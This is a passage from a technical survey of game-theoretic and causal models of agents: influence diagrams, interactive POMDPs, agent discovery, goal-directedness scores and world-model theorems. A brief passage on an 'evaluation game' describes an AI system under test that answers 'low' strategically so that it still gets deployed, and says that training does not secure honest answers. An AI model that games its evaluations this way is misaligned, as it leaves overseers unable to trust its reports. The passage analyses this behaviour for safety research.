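The fifth requirement for an agent layer was that it could model a worker who is wrong about what the firm thinks a degree proves. We can build such a model from the original hiring game and two assumptions at the bottom of the hierarchy. The worker thinks the firm expects only hard-working people to study, but the firm actually thinks education has nothing to do with temperament.

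The worker believes that the firm hires graduates and rejects everyone else. A degree then seems to add 5 to a worker's payoff, which is more than studying subtracts for either kind of worker, so everyone studies. The real firm believes each applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2 and hires them all. Workers get an average payoff of 7/2, but would have got 5 without studying. The model meets the requirement and also shows that the mistake lowers the average payoff by 3/2.

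Adding another level can leave an agent's decision undetermined. Suppose the firm finds out how workers reason and now expects all of them to study. It will hire graduates, but we can't tell what it will do if a non-graduate applies. The firm gave this no chance of happening, so its beliefs don't define the probability that such an applicant is hard-working. Workers who foresee the firm's choice will keep studying if we assume it rejects non-graduates, and stop if we assume it hires them.

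Foxabbott and colleagues try to avoid such gaps by assuming *open-mindedness*, which means that an agent gives some probability, for each observation it might make, to a game where that observation could arise. However, their formal condition only requires the observation to be among the possible values in the diagram. The observation can still have probability zero under the diagram's fixed policies, as it does here, which leaves the expected utility that the method needs undefined. The method also has trouble with untested plans, which made the effect of a secret university order so uncertain.

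### Networks of influence diagrams

Influence diagrams could represent conflicting beliefs well before 2025. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, describe a network whose nodes, called blocks, are themselves MAIDs. One block may represent reality, and each of the others a way somebody thinks about it. Inside a block, a special chance node gives the probability, according to one agent, that another agent uses each block to make a particular decision. Links between blocks can form a loop, so two blocks are enough to represent an endless chain of "I think that you think that I think".

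Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop the assumption of a common prior, and give an example in which two baseball managers disagree about how fast a runner is, although Foxabbott and colleagues write that these networks assume one. II-MAIDs are therefore less of a departure than they appear. They mainly add an explicit list of everyone's beliefs, an existence proof for that setting and the bottom-up solution.

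To solve a network, one copies the variables of every block into a single large MAID and looks for a Nash equilibrium. An ordinary MAID can therefore express mistaken beliefs if the modeller gives it separate copies of the variables for each way of thinking. But the graph no longer shows which copies are real, and Gal and Pfeffer call the diagram for one baseball example hard to understand, even though it combines only three small blocks. The size of the MAID is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. Writing the same situation in Harsanyi's format can take exponentially more space, because each type of each agent needs a full joint distribution over the types of all the other agents.

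A network can also represent an agent that distrusts its own future judgment. In one example, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to raise production. Advertising increases the chance of high sales from 50% to 70%, but the company knows that once it has advertised, it will overestimate the chance as 90% and raise production. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that it should not advertise.

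This conclusion is wrong for the profits listed. Raising production after advertising earns 28 on average, compared with 23 for leaving production alone and at most 15 without advertising. The conclusion would hold if an advertised and overstocked product lost 120 when sales were low, instead of 70. Advertising would then earn the overconfident company 13 on average, so it would do better not to advertise and earn 15. A company that could trust itself not to raise production would advertise and earn 23.

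### Following another agent's beliefs over time

Doshi, Zeng and Chen point out in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* that MAIDs and networks of influence diagrams apply to games that agents play once. In longer interactions, agents keep learning about each other. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) extend it to an *interactive POMDP* by making a model of the other agent part of the state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to physical states and to models of the other agent, and updates them after every step.

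An agent's model of another agent can be as simple as "acts at random", or it can include that agent's beliefs, rewards, senses and view of how the world works. The agents can differ on all of these. An agent can change another's model only by affecting what that agent observes.

In the standard example, two agents each face two doors. One door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. On its last turn, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Two growls from the same side make it 97% sure. But whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If the other agent opened a door between the two growls, only the second growl counts, and the agent is only 85% sure. The agent therefore has to judge whether the other was confident enough to open a door,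 which depends on what the other heard.

The recursion ends with a level-0 agent, which treats everyone else as noise in the environment. Each agent does what is best given its beliefs, so no equilibrium is needed. This avoids choosing among several equilibria and covers opponents who aren't playing one. But an agent may fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. Allowing unlimited depth doesn't help, because an agent that could model every opponent would have to model opponents who were modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem).

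Nested reasoning takes a lot of computation. With M candidate models at each of l levels, an agent has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Solving even one is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited number. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes why inference and planning can't be separated. To infer another agent's beliefs from its actions, an agent has to work out what the other would plan under each belief, and to plan its own actions, it has to work out what the other will infer from them.

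*Interactive influence diagrams* represent the same problem as a graph, with a special node whose values are the candidate models of the other agent. Doshi and colleagues note that the single-step version is a type of network of influence diagrams. The number of candidate models can grow with each step. In the tiger game, the other agent can hear six combinations of growls, creaking doors and silence, so one model of it can become six after one step and 1,296 after four.

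Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, reduce the number of models of the other agent by merging those that predict the same behaviour. This loses nothing, because a model affects the agent's own choice only through the behaviour it predicts. They also merge models that predict the same action at a single step, which leaves at most one group per action but can make the solution approximate. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) instead predicts the other agent's behaviour as if that agent could see everything. The time this prediction takes grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the number of steps. However, this method can't represent what the other agent doesn't know, which is often the reason for using such a model.

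Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of recursion makes measuring how far an agent is pursuing a goal intractable once agents influence one another. Zeng and Doshi largely agree about exact solutions, which they consider feasible only for simple problems. Merging makes somewhat larger problems manageable, but they test it only on problems with two agents.

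| | What agents can disagree about | Solution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAID with a hidden chance move | only what follows from different observations | Nash equilibrium | everyone must share a prior |
| Network of influence diagrams | probabilities, payoffs, how others decide, their own future choices | equilibrium of one large MAID | variables copied for each block and agent |
| II-MAID | the whole game, including who sees what | Nash equilibrium or recursive best response | beliefs for every agent in every subjective game |
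| Interactive POMDP or influence diagram | the state, how the world works, senses, rewards, each other's beliefs | best response from one agent's point of view | exponential in depth, and in time unless models are merged |

### Where would the beliefs come from?

In all of these formalisms, the modeller has to decide which games each agent considers possible, how probable it thinks each one is, and what it thinks the other agents believe. Foxabbott and colleagues acknowledge that even the "true" game may be only the modeller's opinion.

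Gal and Pfeffer show that a program can sometimes learn the hierarchy from play. In their rock-paper-scissors network, Bob has an algorithm that predicts Alice's next move from past ones. If it predicts rock, he can play paper. But Alice may expect that and play scissors, in which case he should play rock, and if she expects that too, she will play paper. These three levels of reasoning cover all three of Alice's moves, and deeper levels would only repeat them, so the network stops there. After every round, Bob's program revises its estimate of which level Alice is using.

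Gal and Pfeffer's program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best programs from an earlier competition, and won every match. They limited the other programs' memory to 100 rounds, although their own used only four. They also stopped the competition winner from returning to random play when it was losing, because random play would have hidden its reasoning. Few real situations offer 3,000 rounds against one opponent under fixed rules.

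An applicant may choose only once whether to go to university, and a modeller can infer little from that choice about the applicant's beliefs. If everyone studies, they may be in the equilibrium where the firm would reject a non-graduate, or the firm may be willing to hire anyone and they are all mistaken about it. Data on who studies and who gets a job can't distinguish the two cases. A modeller who can give each agent any beliefs can explain almost any behaviour afterwards. This is an argument for assuming a common prior even where it isn't true, since it leaves the modeller fewer beliefs to invent.

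The depth is easier to choose than the beliefs, because one can add levels until the predicted behaviour stops changing. This happens quickly in the evaluation game. If the system thinks the evaluator already expects it to say "low" every time, deploying after "low" is still worth 0.4, so the system keeps saying "low". In the hiring game, an extra level can change the prediction, depending on what we assume about an applicant the firm never expected. The right depth there depends on how far workers and firms actually think ahead, which is an empirical question.

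For people, researchers could answer part of that question with a survey, asking employers what they think a degree shows and applicants what they think employers believe. For an AI system under evaluation, the most important belief is what it thinks the test is for. Evaluators can ask it, but the impossibility theorem for eliciting latent knowledge shows that rewarding correct answers in training doesn't guarantee an honest answer.

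## How do we know which variables are decisions and whose they are?

In every diagram so far, we assumed the modeller knew who the agents were and what each controlled. That assumption is reasonable for a worker and a firm, but less so for a machine-learning system built from several trained parts. A world model learned from data may contain only variables and their dependencies, in which case someone has to work out which variables are decisions.

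*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to identify decisions and the agents that make them by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

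A thermostat fails the test too. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. According to Kenton and colleagues, the same is true of most reinforcement learning systems and their training. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer adapts. This is less true of today's language models, which can often adjust without retraining if they are told that a command now does something else.

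### Finding the agent in a three-square world

In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

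The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, as in a mechanised graph. The mechanism variables are, in the same order, the rule behind the move, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. Suppose we don't know which of the three ordinary variables is a decision.

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, we hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse time to learn this, it starts going left. It also switches if we make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. Arrows therefore run from both of these mechanisms to the rule behind the move.
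2. Find out which arrows reflect something the mouse wants for its own sake. We first cut a variable off from its effects and check whether the response remains. The response to the cheese remains, because the cheese has no further effects in the model. The response to the ice disappears, because a mouse whose position has no bearing on the cheese has no reason to care about slipping.
3. Cut the responding variable off from its effects and check that the response now stops. If the mouse's moves no longer affect its position, it has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. Ice that melted because someone had moved a warm piece of cheese would fail this check, since it would melt whether or not anything depended on it.
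4. Label the variables. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Only the arrow from the cheese to the rule behind the move passes both checks. So the move is the decision, the cheese is the utility, and the position is an ordinary chance variable.

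Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its utilities, and these links connect all its decisions and utilities to each other but to nobody else's.
2. Agents know about every change to a mechanism and respond by playing a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one.
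4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows running into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way at all.

The fourth assumption is close to the definition of an agent, so the theorem shows that the procedure finds whatever fits that definition, but not whether the definition is a good one.

### The answer depends on the variables

One of their examples has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of the thermometer's readings. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. All three diagrams describe the same designer, and each is sensible given the variables it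 includes.

The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In a common type of reinforcement learning system, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an *actor* uses those estimates to pick an action. The procedure finds two agents with different utilities if the model includes variables for the critic's estimates and their accuracy, but only one agent if it includes just the action, the resulting state and the reward. An earlier diagram of the system treated only the critic as an agent, which led to the wrong conclusion that the system had no incentive to influence the state.

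A similar problem arises with Jones and his robot mower. If the diagram has a single node for their shared payoff, the procedure assigns both decisions to one agent, because terminal arrows run from that node to both decision rules. The shared node breaks the first assumption, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge for assistance games in general. With a separate payoff node for each, as in the earlier diagram, the procedure would find two agents, provided an experimenter could change the robot's payoff without changing Jones's.

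The procedure can also expose mistakes in a diagram. The repaired recommender from the section on incentives was supposed to have no reason to change users' opinions, since its score came from a model of their original ones. To test this, we could change how strongly opinions respond to posts, rebuild the click model from fresh data and retrain the recommender. If it chose different posts, it would be adapting to the way it influences people. The graph of ordinary variables would be the same either way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical incentive tests only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

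### What would we have to do to a firm?

The hiring game has five ordinary variables and five mechanisms, which makes 90 ordered pairs to test. The tests work even though the game has several equilibria, because each test fixes every mechanism except one. When the workers' rule is fixed and known, the firm can choose a best response without guessing which equilibrium it is in.

Fixing the workers' rule is much harder in a real labour market than in the model. Suppose we could arrange for nobody to study, so that half of the applicants are hard-working and the firm hires every applicant. If we then fine the firm 5 for every lazy employee, hiring gives it (3 − 7)/2 = −2 on average and rejecting gives it −1/2, so it stops hiring. This shows that the firm responds to its payoff. For the final check, we would have to remove all the effects of its job offers, so that it got the same staff and profit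 whatever it told applicants, and see whether it ignored the fine. A government could impose the fine, but nobody could run this last experiment on a real firm.

Less may be enough if one can live with mistakes. The procedure still finds every decision, and perhaps some variables that aren't decisions, as long as

- the model includes the agent's utility or something on the way to it,
- that variable matters enough to shape what the agent does,
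- the experimenter can change it enough to alter the agent's best policy, and
- the agent can learn about the change.

Taxes and regulations sometimes meet these conditions, though other things often change at the same time, as they did with the British insurance ban.

The procedure is most practical for software, where experiments are easy to run. For people and firms, it is mainly a thought experiment that requires the modeller to state what each agent would respond to and why.

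### A score instead of a verdict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer and that this answer depends on which variables the modeller calls mechanisms. The modeller could equally draw the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The causal structure would be the same, but the procedure would find no agent.

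Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much a supposed goal helps us predict what a system does. One chooses a possible decision D and a possible utility function U. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, one takes the most random policy that reaches it, which allows for agents of every level of skill. The score compares the best of these predictions with a uniform guess:

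MEG_U(π) = max E_π[log π′(D | pa_D) − log(1/k)]

where π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the most random policies and k is the number of options. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

A mouse that can see which side the cheese is on might walk towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always walks away, since it is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by chance.

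If we don't know an agent's goal, we can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal policies in a grid world with a cliff, widening the goal region in steps. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than its real one explained its behaviour better.

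In a game, the score also depends on the equilibrium. We can score the worker and the firm separately, each time treating the other's rule as fixed. When nobody studies and the firm hires everyone, each does what is strictly best and scores 0.69. In the mixed equilibrium, hard-working people are indifferent about studying and the firm is indifferent about hiring non-graduates, so knowing their aims doesn't help us predict these choices. The worker's score falls to 0.35 and the firm's to 0.17, even though their payoffs are the same and they are just as rational.

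### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their examples target MEG directly. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way as any for the mouse to pursue it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes.

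These two cases cause little trouble. When every policy gives the same expected utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. This is sensible, because behaviour that makes no difference to a goal can't be evidence of having that goal.

It is harder to tell which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another yellow object, but each new distinction requires another variable and another experiment. The grid world with the cliff shows that the best-fitting goal can be the wrong one.

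The same difficulty arises with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes to a goal square. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have been biased towards keys, or it may have treated the key as part of the task.

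In Rajcic and Søgaard's two-agent example, two mice smell the cheese, see each other's decisions and move at the same time. The diagram has arrows in both directions between the decisions, which creates a loop and makes the usual product of probabilities impossible. Two agents can't each see the other's choice before making their own. If the mice move at the same time, neither arrow belongs in the diagram and the example is an ordinary MAID. When the mice compete, a loop remains in the relevance graph, as in the hiring game.

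Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that MAIDs exist for such cases, but they object that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and that the modeller has to assume beforehand whether the mice are cooperating or competing. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

They also object that single-agent measures assume that other agents' decisions have no causal effect on an agent's utility function. Such an effect could be a change in the payoff an agent gets, as when the firm's job offer changes the worker's payoff, which the modeller can represent with an arrow in a MAID. It could also be a change in what the agent wants. A MAID's payoff formulas are fixed, so the modeller would then have to add a chance variable for the agent's tastes, as with Jones and his robot mower.

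The best reply to the general argument is that building a world model doesn't require an objective fact about who has goals, only a way to tell when treating something as an agent improves the forecasts. A modeller can represent an insurer as a fixed table of prices or as a firm that maximises profit, announce a new rule, and see which model predicts the new prices better. The modeller still chooses between the models, but doesn't decide which one predicts better. A graded measure of goal-directedness suits this purpose better than a yes-or-no verdict, provided that it is measured under changes the agent knows about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure covers only the conditions under which the behaviour was observed, and they leave extending it to other conditions for future work. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as useful tools if the people using them are open about the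 assumptions.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a different answer for living things. An organism has to keep itself going, so its most basic goal comes from its own organisation, not from an observer. That could answer the question for a real mouse, but it would not for an AI system whose goal comes from its designer.

Researchers can also look inside artificial agents. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, from which they decoded a rough map of the maze showing the positions of the model and the goal. Such a map helps distinguish an agent that isn't trying to reach the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is, though it doesn't prove that the model is trying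 to reach it.

### Many aims fit the same conduct

Suppose we know that the firm is an agent and want to learn its utilities by watching it. When nobody studies, it hires everyone. It would do this whenever its loss L per lazy employee is below 4, so we learn very little about L from its behaviour.

We could learn more from experiments. If we varied the share of hard-working applicants and told the firm what it was, the firm would start hiring when the share passed L/(4 + L). If it started at one third, L would be 2. But we must already know that hiring a hard worker is worth 4 more to the firm than rejecting one, because we can infer only the ratio of L to that value from the firm's behaviour.

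Some differences in a firm's utility don't affect whom it hires. If we subtracted 10 from the firm's utility whenever an applicant was hard-working, whether or not it hired them, its best hiring rule would stay the same. But the firm would now gain from a lazier population, whereas before it gained from a more hard-working one. Two firms with identical hiring records can therefore have opposite incentives to influence schools.

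*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer rewards from behaviour. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design the environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) establishes limits on what behaviour can reveal when the agent's model of the world differs from the real world.

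### What a capable agent must have learned

Conversely, we can infer an agent's model of the world from its goals and behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The Mr Jones example shows how the proof works. With his usual payoffs (10 for wet grass, minus 4 for watering), if he can't see the weather, he should water whenever the chance of rain is below 60%. Suppose an experimenter makes it rain on a share m of days, chosen at random, and tells Jones what m is. If it naturally rains with probability r, the overall chance of rain is m + (1 − m)r. If Jones stops watering when m reaches 3/7, the experimenter can infer that 3/7 + (4/7)r = 0.6, so the natural probability of rain is r = 0.3.

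The general theorem applies the same idea to every variable that affects the agent's utility. One can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the optimal policies under all mixtures of such interventions. If the policies are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal when that shortfall is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such intervention.

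The theorem covers almost all single-decision diagrams in which the best policy depends on the environment and the decision affects utility only directly, as in prediction tasks. It excludes decisions that also affect utility by changing the environment, which are most of what people mean by acting in the world. The survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which concerns such decisions.

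The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility function is known. If watering reduced Jones's utility by 2.86 instead of 4, a switch at 3/7 would mean that it rains on half of all days. An experimenter could find out which figure is right by replacing the weather entirely with a lottery. Jones would stop watering at a 60% chance of rain if the figure is 4, and at about 71% if it is 2.86. With complete control over the weather, the experimenter could therefore learn both what Jones wants and what he believes.

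Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act on their environment over many steps. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first moves show which one it can achieve more reliably. From many such choices, they estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

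√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with P = 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if n is 51 and 0.03 if n is 501. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to their probability, so a capable agent may know little about them. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything that this method could extract.

The proof requires a finite environment that the agent observes fully, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent only partly observes and to less general agents.

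These theorems could help us build a world model by extracting it from a capable AI system. But they don't supply an agent layer. In an environment whose probabilities never change, other agents can appear only as fixed habits, and we can't use those habits to predict what the agents will do once they learn of a change.

### Learning from several agents at once

When several agents act together, it is hard to separate their intentions from the way the world works. A self-driving car might learn that it starts moving because the car next to it does, when both are responding to a green light. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tries to solve this by adding random actions to the demonstrations.

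Ghosh used three simulated tasks. In one, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In another, two to four agents must reach their goals without colliding. In the third, two agents meet in a corridor with a single passing place. The demonstrations came from expert policies, with a share σ of the actions replaced by random ones. A causal discovery algorithm inferred which earlier variables affected each later one, and a neural network used the resulting graph to weight its inputs when predicting the next state.

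More randomness produced more accurate graphs in all three tasks. It also reduced the prediction error when the agents switched to an adversarial policy, by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation vanished among models trained with the same σ, because the random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. A network without a graph did equally well on the same data.

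The graph did help when agents could see only part of their surroundings. In a stretched version of the two-door task, the network with the graph had 0.53 times the error of the network without it. A network given a deliberately corrupted graph did worse than one given no graph.

Randomness did not help the models cope with a new layout. After Ghosh rearranged the space, the median error rose to 1.9 times its original value for models trained with 1% random actions and to 5.3 times for those trained with 99%. When only the rules of movement changed, the error stayed about the same. Too many random actions can also destroy the cooperation that the demonstrations were meant to show, especially in the corridor, where one agent has to wait for the other.

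Ghosh treats each agent's intentions as a hidden source of confusion to remove. The models learn what happens when two agents enter the corridor together, but not why one would back out. Predicting that would still require knowing the agents' aims and having a way to change what they stand to gain. With people, even the random actions would be a problem, and Ghosh advises against adding them uniformly outside simulations without a separate safety layer.

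## Can the agents' diagram be joined to a larger model that runs over time?

The sixth requirement was tested by connecting decisions, such as a plant manager's, to the model of the nitrogen tank for a year of hourly steps. A single step is easy, because a causal game can include the tank as a set of chance variables. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes a similar format, the semi network-form game, in which physical systems and automation are chance nodes in a Bayesian network and people are decision nodes. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) applies this format to pilots. However, each person in such a game makes only one decision, and most of the difficulty comes from repeating the step.

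### What passes between the two models

Cavolowsky (2025), a survey of learned world models in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, shows agents connected to their environment by sensors and actuators. In a symbolic model, the modeller has to choose which variables serve as the sensors and actuators.

| | Manager and nitrogen tank | Hiring game and labour market |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | gauge reading | own temperament (worker), education (firm) |
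| Options | how much gas to draw this hour | study or not, hire or reject |
| What the larger model receives | amount drawn | who gets a job |
| What it sends back | next hour's level, and lost output if the tank runs dry | next year's applicants, and a rejected worker's prospects |

Labelling each variable with a time keeps the combined graph free of loops. The tank's level at nine o'clock affects how much the manager draws, which affects the level at ten. The two models also have to use the same units. Hammond and colleagues assume by default that every variable has finitely many values, so a modeller has to round the tank's level or extend the definitions to cover continuous values.

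### The hiring game in a labour market

Suppose 100 newcomers enter a town's labour market each year, half of them hard-working. Anyone who doesn't get a job applies again the next year. Each applicant faces a firm with one vacancy, and firms can't see who has applied before. The payoffs are the usual ones.

In the mixed equilibrium, firms hire all graduates and four in five non-graduates. In the first year, 25 people study and the firms reject 15 of the other 75, of whom 5 are hard-working and 10 lazy. Those 15 apply again the next year, so the pool grows to 115 applicants, 55 of them hard-working. Firms are indifferent between hiring and rejecting non-graduates only if a third of them are hard-working, so 30 of the 55 must skip university and 25 must study. If we repeat this, the pool settles at about 119 applicants, and firms reject about 19 a year.

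This calculation is wrong because it still treats a rejection as worth nothing, although a rejected worker now gets another chance. Suppose workers value a payoff next year at 90% of one this year. A hard-working person can always get 4 by studying, so a rejection is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to them, and a job is worth only 1.4 more. A degree that costs 1 is just worthwhile if it raises the chance of a job by 1/1.4, or 5/7. Since firms hire every graduate, they must now hire only 2/7 of non-graduates instead of 4/5. The pool grows to about 288 applicants, and firms reject about 188 a year, ten times as many as before.

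So numbers have to pass between the models in both directions. The labour market supplies the game with applicants and determines what each outcome of the game is worth. The choice of equilibrium matters here too, because in the other two kinds of equilibrium firms hire everyone and there is never a queue.

How much we have to solve again after a change depends on the change:

- If twice as many newcomers arrive in the same proportions, nobody's rule changes and the totals double.
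- If 60 of the 100 newcomers are hard-working and everyone knows it, 40 people study each year instead of 25, but the firms' rule stays the same.
- If the state announces a benefit worth 0.2 for each rejection, a job is worth only 1.2 more than a rejection, and firms hire 1/6 of non-graduates.

If workers and firms haven't heard of a change, we keep their old rules and rerun only the labour market. But in a model that runs for years, they may soon find out, since people notice when queues grow. The modeller has to decide when each agent learns of the change. Causal games provide no rule for this, and Hammond and colleagues leave versions better suited to dynamic settings to future work.

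### The cost of remembering

Suppose an agent sees one yes-or-no signal at each step and then makes one yes-or-no choice. By step t it has seen t signals and made t − 1 earlier choices. If it remembers everything, it can face 2^(2t−1) situations, and its decision rule needs an entry for each. The number is 2 at the first step, 8 at the second and 524,288 at the tenth. If each step is an hour, the number for the last hour of a year has more than 5,000 digits. An agent that never randomises can work out its past choices from the signals, but it can still face 2^t situations.

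Limiting the agent's memory makes its policy smaller, but it can also make the best policy harder to find. If the agent remembers only the last two signals and choices along with the current signal, it never faces more than 32 situations, however long the game lasts. But agents that forget may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, as in the matching pennies example. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also points out that solving a two-player zero-sum game is NP-hard even if only one player has imperfect recall.

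A Markov policy depends only on the current state. A lone agent that sees the whole state can do as well with such a policy as with any other, because the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. But a manager who sees only the gauge and reacts only to its current reading can't take into account, for example, that the last three deliveries came late.

With several agents, Markov policies can also rule out promises and threats. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. They value each round at 90% of the one before. If both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while defecting now is worth 3 + 9 = 12. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) mentions that repeating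 the one-shot equilibrium cannot produce such cooperative equilibria. If the state contains no record of past moves, Markov players defect in every round and get 10. Adding one yes-or-no variable for whether anyone has ever defected makes cooperation possible again, but the modeller has to think of including it beforehand.

### Counting choices without recording names

Often it matters how many agents did something but not which ones. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer (2012), in *Temporal Action-Graph Games*, give the example of twenty cars approaching a three-lane tollbooth in four waves of five. The drivers in each wave see how many cars are already in each lane, then choose their lanes at the same time. Each driver wants a lane with few cars.

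In a direct MAID, the payoff of a driver in the last wave depends on all twenty decisions, so the payoff table has 3²⁰ rows, or about 3.5 billion. A temporal action-graph game instead has a node for each lane, with a running count of the cars that have chosen it. A driver's payoff depends only on the count for the lane that driver chose, which is at most 20.

The counts also help with time, because each new count depends only on the previous one and the latest wave's choices. One can therefore work forward through the game without keeping the full history. Jiang and colleagues timed the computation of expected utilities for 100 random policy profiles, with five cars per wave. A standard method applied to the direct network ran out of memory with more than one wave. The same method with running counts handled up to five waves. Their algorithm handled at least twenty, and took about 21 minutes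 for fourteen. These times don't include finding an equilibrium, which requires many such computations.

Any temporal action-graph game can be rewritten as a MAID by adding the running counts as chance nodes, so a modeller can use these counts and still work with causal games. The labour-market calculation similarly tracked only the numbers of hard-working and lazy applicants. Using counts helps less when identities matter, for instance if a firm trusts one supplier more than another. The algorithm also becomes much slower as the number of options grows.

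### A decision model with open inputs

To connect a causal game to a separate model of a tank, we need variables whose values come from outside. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, define a *structural causal decision model* (SCDM) that allows them. It adds two features to a structural causal game with one agent:

- Some variables may be open inputs, with no probability table or equation until another model supplies their values.
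- Decisions can have constraints that depend on what the agent observes, such as a limit on spending set by the money available.

Two SCDMs can be joined into another SCDM at shared variables, called the *bridge*. Each bridge variable is an open input of one of the two models.

Their main example is a person who lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. They leave it in symbols, so the numbers here are ours. She has 100 in the bank and earns 40 in the first period and 55 in the second. Savings earn 10% interest, and she can't borrow. Her utility from spending c is ln c, and she multiplies second-period utility by 0.9.

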